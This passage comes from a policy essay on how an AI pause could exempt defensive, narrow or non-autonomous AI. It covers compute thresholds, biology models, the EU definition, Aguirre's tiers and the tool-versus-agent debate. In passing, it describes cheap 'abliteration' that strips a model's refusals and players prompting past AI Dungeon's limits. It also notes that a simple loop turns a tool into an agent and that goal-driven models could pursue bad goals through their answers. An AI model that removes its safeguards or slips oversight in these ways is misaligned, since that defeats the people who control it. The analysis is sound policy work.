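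Better algorithms shrink all of these margins. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. An ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when a pause begins would then need 10²², which sixteen chips can supply in a week or two. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Compute needs would fall more slowly if the research restrictions they propose worked.

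DeepSeek-V3 illustrates how quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. It came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, matching GPT-4 by then should have taken about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about a tenth, yet *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* puts its overall quality score within roughly ten percentage points of GPT-4o, a later and better OpenAI model.

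Regulators therefore have to keep lowering the limit. Miotti proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change it immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Each cut hurts honest developers. A company with a lawful defensive model at 9 × 10²³ FLOP could be barred from training the next version, even if its purpose and size stayed the same. But if the limit isn't lowered, attackers can lawfully train better and better models below it.

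Another option is to define the limit relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about thirty public models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025. It forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a fairly steady number of models in the coming years, typically 14 to 16. This would keep a reporting law from covering more and more developers. A relative limit does not help with a pause, because the largest run stops growing when the pause begins, while algorithms may continue to improve.

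### Large and small models in biology

Biology is a difficult test for these limits because its largest models were trained with close to 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3, which designs proteins, has 98 billion weights and was trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. Evo 2 reads and writes DNA, and can predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the training compute of several such models. The table adds the smaller version of Evo 2, whose compute is calculated from its seven billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens, and RoseTTAFold, an older model that predicts protein shapes.

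| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | A new run of this size under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, large version | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| ESM3, large version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| xTrimo | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Evo 2, smaller version | about 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | Free |

Anyone could keep using the existing ESM3 and Evo 2, but a successor of the same size would need a special exception. ESM3 exceeds the training compute limit by only 7%, which is less than the uncertainty in most compute estimates. Its developer could presumably train a slightly smaller model and lose little. Evo 2 used more than twice the limit, so its developer would have to give up more.

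The models at the bottom of the table are a bigger problem. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) reports that training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on eight older chips and cost about $10,000. Sixteen H100s at full speed could do the same arithmetic in six and a half hours. The paper concludes that limiting compute is an impractical way to prevent misuse of such tools. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models, such as ESM3, use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised ones, such as AlphaFold. So a compute limit mostly restricts the broad models and leaves the specialised ones alone, whether or not they are dangerous.

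Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives further reason to doubt that training compute is a good guide to risk in biology. Of the 1,196 models it covers, the few with compute estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI judges that a lack of good data holds the field back more than a lack of compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Some of the models predict how easily a virus spreads or whether drugs still work against it. Such a model could help a health agency recognise a dangerous new strain or help an attacker choose one. If it took 10²⁰ FLOP to train, it would fall below all the fixed limits above.

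The United States once had a lower threshold for biology. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they used "primarily biological sequence data". It did not forbid anything, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that one of the xTrimo models exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six, and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. ESM3 and the large version of Evo 2 are also well over it. But RoseTTAFold was trained with about 270 times less compute than the lower threshold, so even that threshold missed tools that take little compute to train.

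The lower threshold of 10²³ operations covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left another gap. Galactica, a scientific language model, was trained with more than 10²³ operations on data that included protein databases, but most of that data was ordinary text. Epoch AI calculated that a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences in its training data and still not be trained primarily on biological data. A developer could therefore avoid the lower threshold by adding other data. A pause could close this gap by applying the 10²³ threshold to every model, but it would then also forbid many models unrelated to biology.

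### Abilities that training compute misses

Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that a model's ability depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. This assumption holds fairly well for the first large stage of training, but less well for what people do with the model afterwards.

A finished model can produce better results when it runs with more compute. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA in which certain stretches are open to the cell's machinery and others are closed. Evo 2 proposed many short pieces of DNA, two other models predicted how open each would be, and the program kept the best and continued from there. Proposing thirty or more pieces at each step and keeping the top two gave a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose steadily with the compute used for the search. The two models that guided the search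 also scored the designs, so the result still needs confirmation in living cells. But the designs improved without any further training of Evo 2, so a limit on training compute would not have covered the extra compute that improved them.

The cap of sixteen H100s slows anyone who runs a model in secret. But a customer in a monitored facility may run an existing model as much as they can afford, and an inspector would find it hard to tell a long search for flaws from any other long job.

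Fine-tuning takes even less compute. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that later training usually needs far less compute than the first stage but can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. *Thomson* reports that Snowdon-1.1-Small, a model retrained to change its values, took 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, about an eightieth of Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold. That work included the eight-chip, fifteen-minute step described earlier, which was a trial of "abliteration", a way to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Thorough retraining of the kind used for the two main Thomson models, which needed 1.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed the 10²³ limit on further training, but removing a model's safeguards would not.

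The makers of the flaw-finder in the hospital case would not need to train a large model from scratch. They could download DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and train it further on examples of flawed software. They could train on about 45 billion tokens, the equivalent of several hundred thousand books, before reaching 10²² FLOP. That would be a generous exemption for a small security company, but the criminal gang could use it too, and neither would need approval. A treaty would also have to limit the total compute used in successive rounds of training on one model. Otherwise, a developer could split a forbidden run into a dozen permitted ones.

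Drafters disagree about whether to count training after the first stage, such as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend counting only the first stage, though they accept that later work can raise a model's abilities significantly. They would have evaluators fine-tune the model during testing to bring out everything it can do. This makes sense when the threshold only selects models for testing, but a ban based on compute alone has no such tests. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

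Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to give the same answers. Training a model with seven billion weights on ten billion tokens of such answers takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about seven hours on sixteen H100s at full speed. That figure excludes the far larger amount of compute used to train the large model. The small model will probably not match the large one in everything, but it may come close in one skill, which is often all an attacker or a defender needs. A pause leaves existing large models in use, so developers could still distill from them. If the developer starts from an existing small model, distillation is another round of further training, which takes little compute.

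### Limiting data centres instead

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States, but it would not limit any model or training run. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if its peak power is above 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack. This second test does not mention AI, so a new supercomputer for weather forecasting could meet it.

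The bill makes no exception for any use, including hospitals, medical research, computer security and the armed forces. The halt would last until Congress passed laws on many subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection of jobs and electricity bills, and local consent to new sites. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale AI work in countries without comparable laws, with no exception for defensive work.

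The proposal implicitly exempts every existing data centre, as long as the owner does not upgrade it. This exemption is very large. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 20-megawatt site can power some 14,000 of them. Running at half speed, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about forty hours. The largest American laboratories have much bigger sites and could keep training new frontier models in them.

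Inspectors could apply this rule easily because construction sites are hard to hide. But it would not distinguish defensive AI from offensive AI, or narrow AI from general AI. It would make computing power scarcer for everyone, and the existing capacity would tend to go to whoever could pay most, which would usually be a frontier laboratory rather than a hospital.

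## Exempting AI by how narrow it is

A compute limit treats a weather model and a chatbot alike if they use the same amount of training compute. An exemption for narrow AI would allow the weather model at any size and keep the chatbot under the pause. This is closer to what most people mean when they say a pause should spare useful tools. But an official would have to decide how narrow a system is, preferably before anyone trains it.

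### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument for building AI tools instead of AGI. Aguirre, a physicist with ties to the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as combining three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means it has a wide scope, does things its makers never specifically trained it for, and can learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at what it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general. Aguirre's examples include self-driving cars for autonomy, GPT-4 for generality and AlphaFold for intelligence.

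Aguirre expects the worst dangers from systems that combine all three properties, so the proposed rules are stricter for systems that have more of them. The rules rely heavily on safety cases, in which a developer argues in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
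| 1 | One is strong | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Two are strong | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three are strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, a permanent off-switch, robustness to malicious use |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

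Only the top tier is strictly a pause, and it would last until countries agreed to lift it. Its training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its limit on running speed equals about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. Neither limit has an exception for narrow AI, though few narrow systems would come near either one. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

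Tier 3 might work much like a ban. Claude Mythos Preview is presumably strong in all three properties, and its developer would struggle to show that a model so good at exploiting flaws is robust to malicious use. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses the same tiers but is stricter. It would require a mathematical proof that a tier 3 system stays under control and never resists being switched off, which nobody can currently provide for a large neural network.

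Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault. Every company responsible for the system would share this liability, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers who qualified for a "safe harbour" would return to the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to prove fault. One safe harbour covers narrow AI, meaning AI with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" that it was specifically designed and trained for. Others cover AI that is weak, passive, provably safe or trained with little compute. For the narrow safe harbour, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor.

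The safe harbour for narrow systems removes only the extra liability, so a self-driving car would still have to meet every rule that applies to it now. If it drives as well as an expert, it is strong in two properties and belongs in tier 2, one tier above GPT-4. The higher tier makes sense because a car's mistake can kill someone directly, whereas GPT-4 mostly produces text for a person to act on.

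Aguirre's count of properties works less well for misuse. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* for companies that release models similarly asks whether a model could help with biological or cyber attacks "even if focused on a specific task". Both are right to make this exception. A pause that exempted everything narrow would allow the virology system and wrongly block a general model too weak to hurt anyone.

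### Tegmark's tools

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, also wants tools instead of AGI, but in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he defines "tool AI" as any AI that people can control and use for particular purposes. Such a tool can be fairly general. Tegmark counts today's military AI as a tool because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

AGI does not qualify because nobody knows how to control it. Tegmark would therefore pause its deployment until companies show that it is safe, as regulators do with new drugs. They would have to quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do when they show that an engine's chance of failure is below 0.0001% per hour. The safety standards would also cover the development of AGI that might prove uncontrollable. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow,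 whereas Aguirre's compute limits would need an international agreement.

Tegmark's definition is better for defenders, because a general model that repairs software could count as a tool. But a model that its user can control can still be stolen, and the flaw-finder from the hospital example would work just as well for the gang that stole it. Tegmark proposes tougher safety standards for riskier tools, just as the law is tougher on fentanyl than on hammers. This is sensible, but the standards would then have to separate defence from offence, and Tegmark does not say how.

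According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark has also pointed to biotechnology, where society restricts human cloning and still gets vaccines. The comparison works better for AGI than for computer security, because a laboratory can make vaccines without learning to clone people, whereas a program has to find a security flaw before it can repair it.

### Three ways to measure generality

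Aguirre's scheme needs a way to tell strong generality from weak. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, examined several possible tests while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. They warned that one draft definition might be broad enough to include linear regression, a simple method of fitting a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of European start-ups thought their own systems were general-purpose under that draft, and another 13% were unsure.

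The most obvious test is to count the tasks a model can do. Under one proposal, a system would count as general if it could do about ten or more tasks from an official list. The result depends on how finely the list divides work. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 tasks and another of 300 broader activities. The longer list treats recommending an economic policy and advising on one as separate tasks. An official also has to decide how well a model must do a task for it to count, because even a crude autocomplete program can produce a bad report. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers may misrepresent their systems' capabilities to avoid scrutiny. Under a pause, developers would have a strong reason to make a model look less capable than it is.

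A second measure is the range of the training data. Its advantage is that an inspector can examine the data before training starts. But a model can learn a single skill from varied data. A speech transcriber may learn from sermons, football commentary and medical lectures in fifty languages and still only be able to turn speech into text.

The ability to learn new tasks is probably closest to what people mean by "general". A face-recognition system works only on faces until someone retrains it, whereas a language model can often pick up a new task from a description and a few examples. Nobody can test for this ability before the model exists. Uuk and colleagues add that some abilities appear only in larger models and may stay hidden until a user gives the right input. Failing to find new abilities is therefore weak evidence that a model is narrow.

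These measures give different results for the same real systems. The table applies them to the transcriber, two scientific and game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, and a security scanner that a company built on a language model.

| System | Range of tasks | Range of training data | Ability to learn new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large speech transcriber | Narrow | Broad | Narrow |
| AlphaFold 3 (structures of biological molecules) | Narrow | Narrow | Fairly broad, with retraining |
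| MuZero (board and video games) | Narrow for each trained copy | Narrow | Broad within games |
| Flaw scanner built on a language model | Narrow as sold | Broad | Broad |

Whether an AI system counts as narrow can depend on whether an official examines the training method or a single trained model. The MuZero method can learn chess, Go and dozens of video games, but DeepMind trained a separate model for each game. Aguirre lists MuZero as strongly general, which is reasonable for the method, but an inspector who looked only at the chess model would call it narrow.

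### The European Union's working definition

The EU's AI Act puts this idea into law by defining a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies could dispute what those words mean, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate either language, including speech and computer code, or images or video from text.

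The compute threshold is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the draft guidelines set it at 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its sample, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, were not the kind it wanted to regulate. The Commission set the second condition because it considers language more versatile than any other kind of output, since a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

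The guidelines give several examples of models that were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, and still fall outside the definition. A model that only forecasts weather or plays chess is excluded because it does not generate language, images or video from text. A speech transcriber meets that criterion because it writes text, but the Commission still excludes it if transcribing is all it can do well. The Commission treats models that only read text aloud or sharpen images the same way. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

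The Commission and Aguirre classify some models differently. Aguirre does not consider image generators strongly general, but the Commission normally counts those that work from text prompts as general because they can produce a wide variety of pictures. The Commission leaves out models that only play games, whereas Aguirre counts MuZero as general. If one country based its exemption on Aguirre's examples and another used the Commission's, developers of image generators and game-playing systems would have a reason to move to the country that exempts them.

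A company whose model meets the definition can carry on without a pause if it documents the model, gives information to businesses that build on it, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models, which the law presumes to be those above 10²⁵ FLOP, also have to assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, reported that the 10²³ threshold still applied and that the Commission could impose fines from 2 August. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

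An advantage of using this definition in a pause is that an inspector could check a model before it is trained, because the developer already knows how much compute it will use and what kind of output it will produce. The hospital alarm would pass easily because it is tiny and produces only warnings. A large weather model would pass too, although at 10²⁴ FLOP it would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

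The exceptions would be harder to apply. No one can tell whether a large transcription model can do anything else until the developer has finished the training that a pause is supposed to control. The definition would also cover many models well below the frontier. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the threshold when the guidelines came out, and possibly 126 more. Requiring the developer of a modest translation model to keep records is tolerable, but banning the model's successor would be hard to justify.

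The test on outputs would also exempt some dangerous systems. Evo 2 is far above the compute threshold, but it generates DNA sequences, which are not on the Commission's list. The Commission could still call it general-purpose if it did enough different things well. A model that only designed more infectious viruses would be too narrow for that, so an exemption based on this definition would cover it at any size.

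### A narrow product on a general model

The security scanner in the table is the hardest case for any exemption based on narrowness. Its customers see a program that reads software and lists flaws, but it runs on a language model that can also write essays, explain chemistry and, with the right instructions, attack the software it has just read. Such products are common. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) noted that one general language system could be the basis for several hundred specialised ones, such as chatbots, translators and advertisement generators.

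A government could base the exemption only on what the product does. The scanner and any other product that does one job would then be exempt, but the company could train a new frontier model as long as it sold the model only inside a scanner. Users may also be able to get around the product's limits. Uuk and colleagues describe *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that they could use the rest of GPT-3's abilities by writing suitable prompts. Someone who stole the scanner's weights could use the model's other abilities without such prompts.

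This approach would also depend heavily on how the developer describes the product. EU law already relies on such descriptions for high-risk uses of AI. According to Mayer Brown, officials determine a system's intended purpose from its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is practical when the consequence is more paperwork. Under a pause, a developer could truthfully describe a product as narrow in purpose even if the underlying model were general, and choosing that description would protect billions of dollars of investment.

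Alternatively, the government could look only at the underlying model. Inspectors would then check a few large training runs instead of hundreds of products. The company could not train a new general model for its scanner, however good the scanner was. But anything built on a lawful base model would also be lawful, including a program that writes attacks. This approach would also miss dangerous models that were narrow from the start, such as the virology system.

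Regulating both closes some of these gaps. Under the AI Act, the company that supplies a base model remains responsible for it when another company builds it into a product, and the second company is responsible for the product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The flaw-finder's developers planned to use less than 10²² FLOP of further training, which is less than a hundredth of that threshold. A modification that small can still change what a model is good at, so under a pause the product would have to be checked thoroughly.

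Aguirre's scheme also covers both layers. The scanner would probably not qualify for the narrow safe harbour, because nobody designed and trained its base model specifically to find flaws, but it could qualify on compute. Aguirre adds the compute of the base model to that of any fine-tuning. For a distilled model, he also adds the compute of the larger model it learned from, which stops a company from passing off a small copy of a huge model as a small model. A scanner built on DeepSeek-V3 would still total only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The safe harbour could extend to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the scanner would escape the extra liability.

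A scanner that is built on a general model and finds flaws as well as an expert would still fall under the tiers. It is strong in two properties, so its makers would have to register it and get a safety case approved. If it could easily work through a hospital's network unattended, it would move up to tier 3. If the model is widely available, the safety case would have to assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. A company that kept the scanner on its own well-guarded computers might meet that standard, but one that published the weights almost certainly would not. These requirements seem about right for a flaw-finder, though a small security company might not be able to afford the paperwork.

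The makers could try to avoid the problem by training a scanner only on software, but it would probably be worse at finding flaws. Aguirre observes that driving looks like a narrow task but takes a lot of knowledge about the world to do reliably. Finding flaws is similar, because recognizing that a nurse's account should not be able to change a prescription requires an understanding of what the program is for. Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvements. An exemption only for narrow models would therefore suit medical imaging much better than computer security.

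### Building on models that already exist

Supporters of a pause can reply that the scanner's makers can use an existing general model instead of a new one. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-4 and already find serious flaws, so the reply has become more convincing.

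Webb assumed, however, that developers could keep improving models of that size and fine-tune them freely. Scher and colleagues would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP. The flaw-finder would fit within that limit, but a more ambitious specialist model might not. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed compute budget could spend half of it on a general model and half on making that model excellent at a narrower range of tasks. If the general model were DeepSeek-V3, the second half would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times what the treaty would allow.

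The base model would also become outdated, knowing less each year about the programming languages and medical devices that hospitals use. Developers could partly make up for this by giving it current manuals to read while it works, which requires no training.

The exemption would not give attackers a new general model, whether the base model is open-weight or closed. A closed base model would also keep the hospital ahead of most attackers for as long as the model's weights stayed secure.

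Aguirre proposes a national programme in which AI would rewrite existing software in a form that people can prove secure. If a government ran this programme on a closed model it already had, a hospital could receive the rewritten software without holding the model that finds the flaws. The hospital would still have to install the updates before attackers could learn about the flaws from them.

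## Exempting AI by how much it acts on its own

A pause could forbid AI that acts on its own and exempt AI that only advises. The flaw scanner from the previous section fails a test of narrowness because it runs on a general model, but this rule could still allow it if people direct it and approve what it does.

### Degrees of autonomy

Aguirre treats autonomy and generality as separate properties because a system can have one without the other. A trading program that buys and sells shares within microseconds does only one job, but it acts too fast for anyone to approve each order. A chatbot that answers questions about law, chemistry and cooking is general, but nothing happens until someone acts on an answer.

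*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies the levels to the flaw-finder from the hospital case.

| Level | The user's role | The flaw-finder at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A technician opens a program and asks about suspicious lines |
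| 2 | Collaborator | The technician and the flaw-finder divide up the work, and the technician can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The flaw-finder plans and runs the search, and asks the technician what matters most |
| 4 | Approver | The flaw-finder works alone but needs permission to install a repair |
| 5 | Observer | The flaw-finder installs repairs itself while the technician watches |

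A pause could exempt everything up to level 3 or 4. The levels of driving automation are a precedent, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites them as proof that regulation can build on such a scale. But an AI agent's level is much easier to change than a car's. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The hospital might move its flaw-finder from level 4 to level 5 by changing a setting.

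An inspector would also need a new kind of test. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy test capability, meaning how well an agent performs, rather than how much it involves its user. A highly capable model has little autonomy if it has to ask its user before every step. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. But their definition of a user includes other AI systems, so a law would have to require a human approver, or a company could have one model approve another's work.

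### Whether tools would stay tools

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested relying on AI tools in 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals safe. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked the simpler option of building AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

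This argument depends on three premises: developers can separate working out the best action from carrying it out, a system that stops after working it out is much safer, and such a system is useful enough that people can do without agents. An exemption for tools also needs a way to keep people from turning them into agents.

Karnofsky later had doubts about separating tools from agents. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky still saw potential in the tool approach but now thought it more likely to prove infeasible. Some campaigners for a halt go further. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to be effective tends to make it behave more like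 an agent, so engineers cannot make it docile just by wanting to.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, mainly disputed the premise about usefulness in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that people want to reach their destination, so they will prefer an AI that drives them there to one that gives excellent directions. Requiring a person to approve every action also slows the process. If human decisions take up half the time, even a perfect AI can at most double the speed. Users who remove the person will therefore outcompete those who don't.

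Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment or look something up, while a tool can only use the information it is given. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, disputed the idea that usefulness leads to one powerful, general agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation service could draw on vast knowledge of history and chemistry and still only turn one text into another. Other services would help develop anything new that people needed. Drexler concluded that there was little practical reason to build a self-modifying general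 agent, though some services, such as self-driving cars, would themselves be agents.

This is a good answer to Branwen's claim about general agents, but it does not give legislators a dividing line. Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services could help people build such agents, and that somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. Bad actors could also use the services.

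In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that removing a system's ability to act is enough to make it safe. They point out that language models learn by imitating people, who have goals and sometimes deceive each other. Further training then rewards the models for particular results. A model with a bad goal could still pursue it through its answers, because people act on them.

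Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by answering questions. One part would generate explanations for observations, giving more weight to simple explanations that fit the data. Another would average over those explanations to estimate how probable an answer is. Suppose two equally probable explanations fit a hospital's records, and only one implies that a software repair will break the prescription system. The Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of failure, while an ordinary model might rely on one explanation and give a confident wrong answer.

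The proposal contradicts Branwen's claim that intelligence requires action. Bengio and colleagues believe a system can propose hypotheses and design experiments without being an agent, but nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a frontier model. The methods the proposal would build on had so far worked only on much smaller problems.

A pause could easily make it harder to test the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues. In the long term, they want to train the system from scratch, and its answers become reliable only with enough computing power. An exemption based on autonomy would allow this training, but the compute limit proposed by Scher and colleagues might not. The Scientist AI could also check an agent's proposed actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say that such a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so a guard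 for a frontier agent would have to be a frontier model.

Branwen seems to have been right about demand. Customers want agents, so companies now sell them. That is a strong reason to expect a voluntary preference for tools to fail, but a weaker reason to expect a legal ban to fail, since the law often forbids profitable things. Karnofsky had already replied that if people are tempted to launch unsafe agents to gain power, the remedy is security measures to stop them.

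But a ban on all agents would go too far. Suppose the hospital's network alarm could disconnect an infected computer without involving a technician. It would be at level 5, but its knowledge would cover little beyond network traffic, and it could take only one action. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents like this might be safe to operate if their abilities and possible actions are limited enough. A mistaken disconnection could still hurt a patient, but the hospital can plan for that risk, and ordinary safety rules would address it better than a pause.

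### Repairing software without people

Software repair is a harder case, because the systems that do it well need broad abilities and a lot of freedom. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether machines could do the whole job. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs like those that hospitals, banks and utilities rely on. In the final, systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls it the largest evaluation of autonomous flaw analysis.

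The rules forbade human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second. The systems scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and repairing it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the August 2025 final. Between them, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, or 68%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures had been 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. Teams submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. (Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.)

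The average task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts as a task a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, an assessment of a bug report, or a combination of these. Computing and language models for all the systems cost $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. That overstates what one system would need, because seven systems were searching the same code. Both figures are low for this kind of work. DARPA notes that companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

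The systems were also useful outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found another 83 flaws in real software by March 2026 as part of a follow-up programme. DARPA also tracked how the finalists worked with the software's maintainers during the programme.

A ban on autonomous AI would block these systems as they ran in the final. How much defenders would lose depends on what a person has to approve. A rule that requires approval for every step would end this kind of work, because the systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models during the final, and spending ten seconds approving each one would have taken more than 5,000 hours.

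A rule that requires approval only before a repair is installed would take much less time to follow. One team scored with a repair of more than 300 lines, which takes time to check, but four teams produced single-line repairs. If a technician needs 15 minutes on average to check each repair, 300 repairs would take 75 hours, or about two working weeks. That delay matters when attackers are racing to use the same flaws, but the hospital could reduce it by hiring a second technician. The check may also catch a repair that removes the flaw but breaks something else.

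The approval rule does little to stop an attacker. The gang that stole the flaw-finder could run it at level 4 and approve every step themselves. They could even run it at level 1, where it would only point out weak places in a hospital's software and explain how an intruder might use them. In both cases, a gang member would be the human in charge that the exemption requires. A ban on autonomy mainly limits how many hospitals the gang can attack at once, because each attack needs somebody at the keyboard. That would help against a small gang, but much less against an intelligence service with hundreds of staff.

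Bengio and colleagues also concede that someone could use the Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write propaganda, although it has no goals and takes no action. An exemption based on autonomy is therefore much better suited to preventing loss of control than to preventing misuse.

### Turning a tool into an agent

A short program can make a model that answers questions act on its own. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, asks what to do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the description and asks again. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent this way, possibly by accident.

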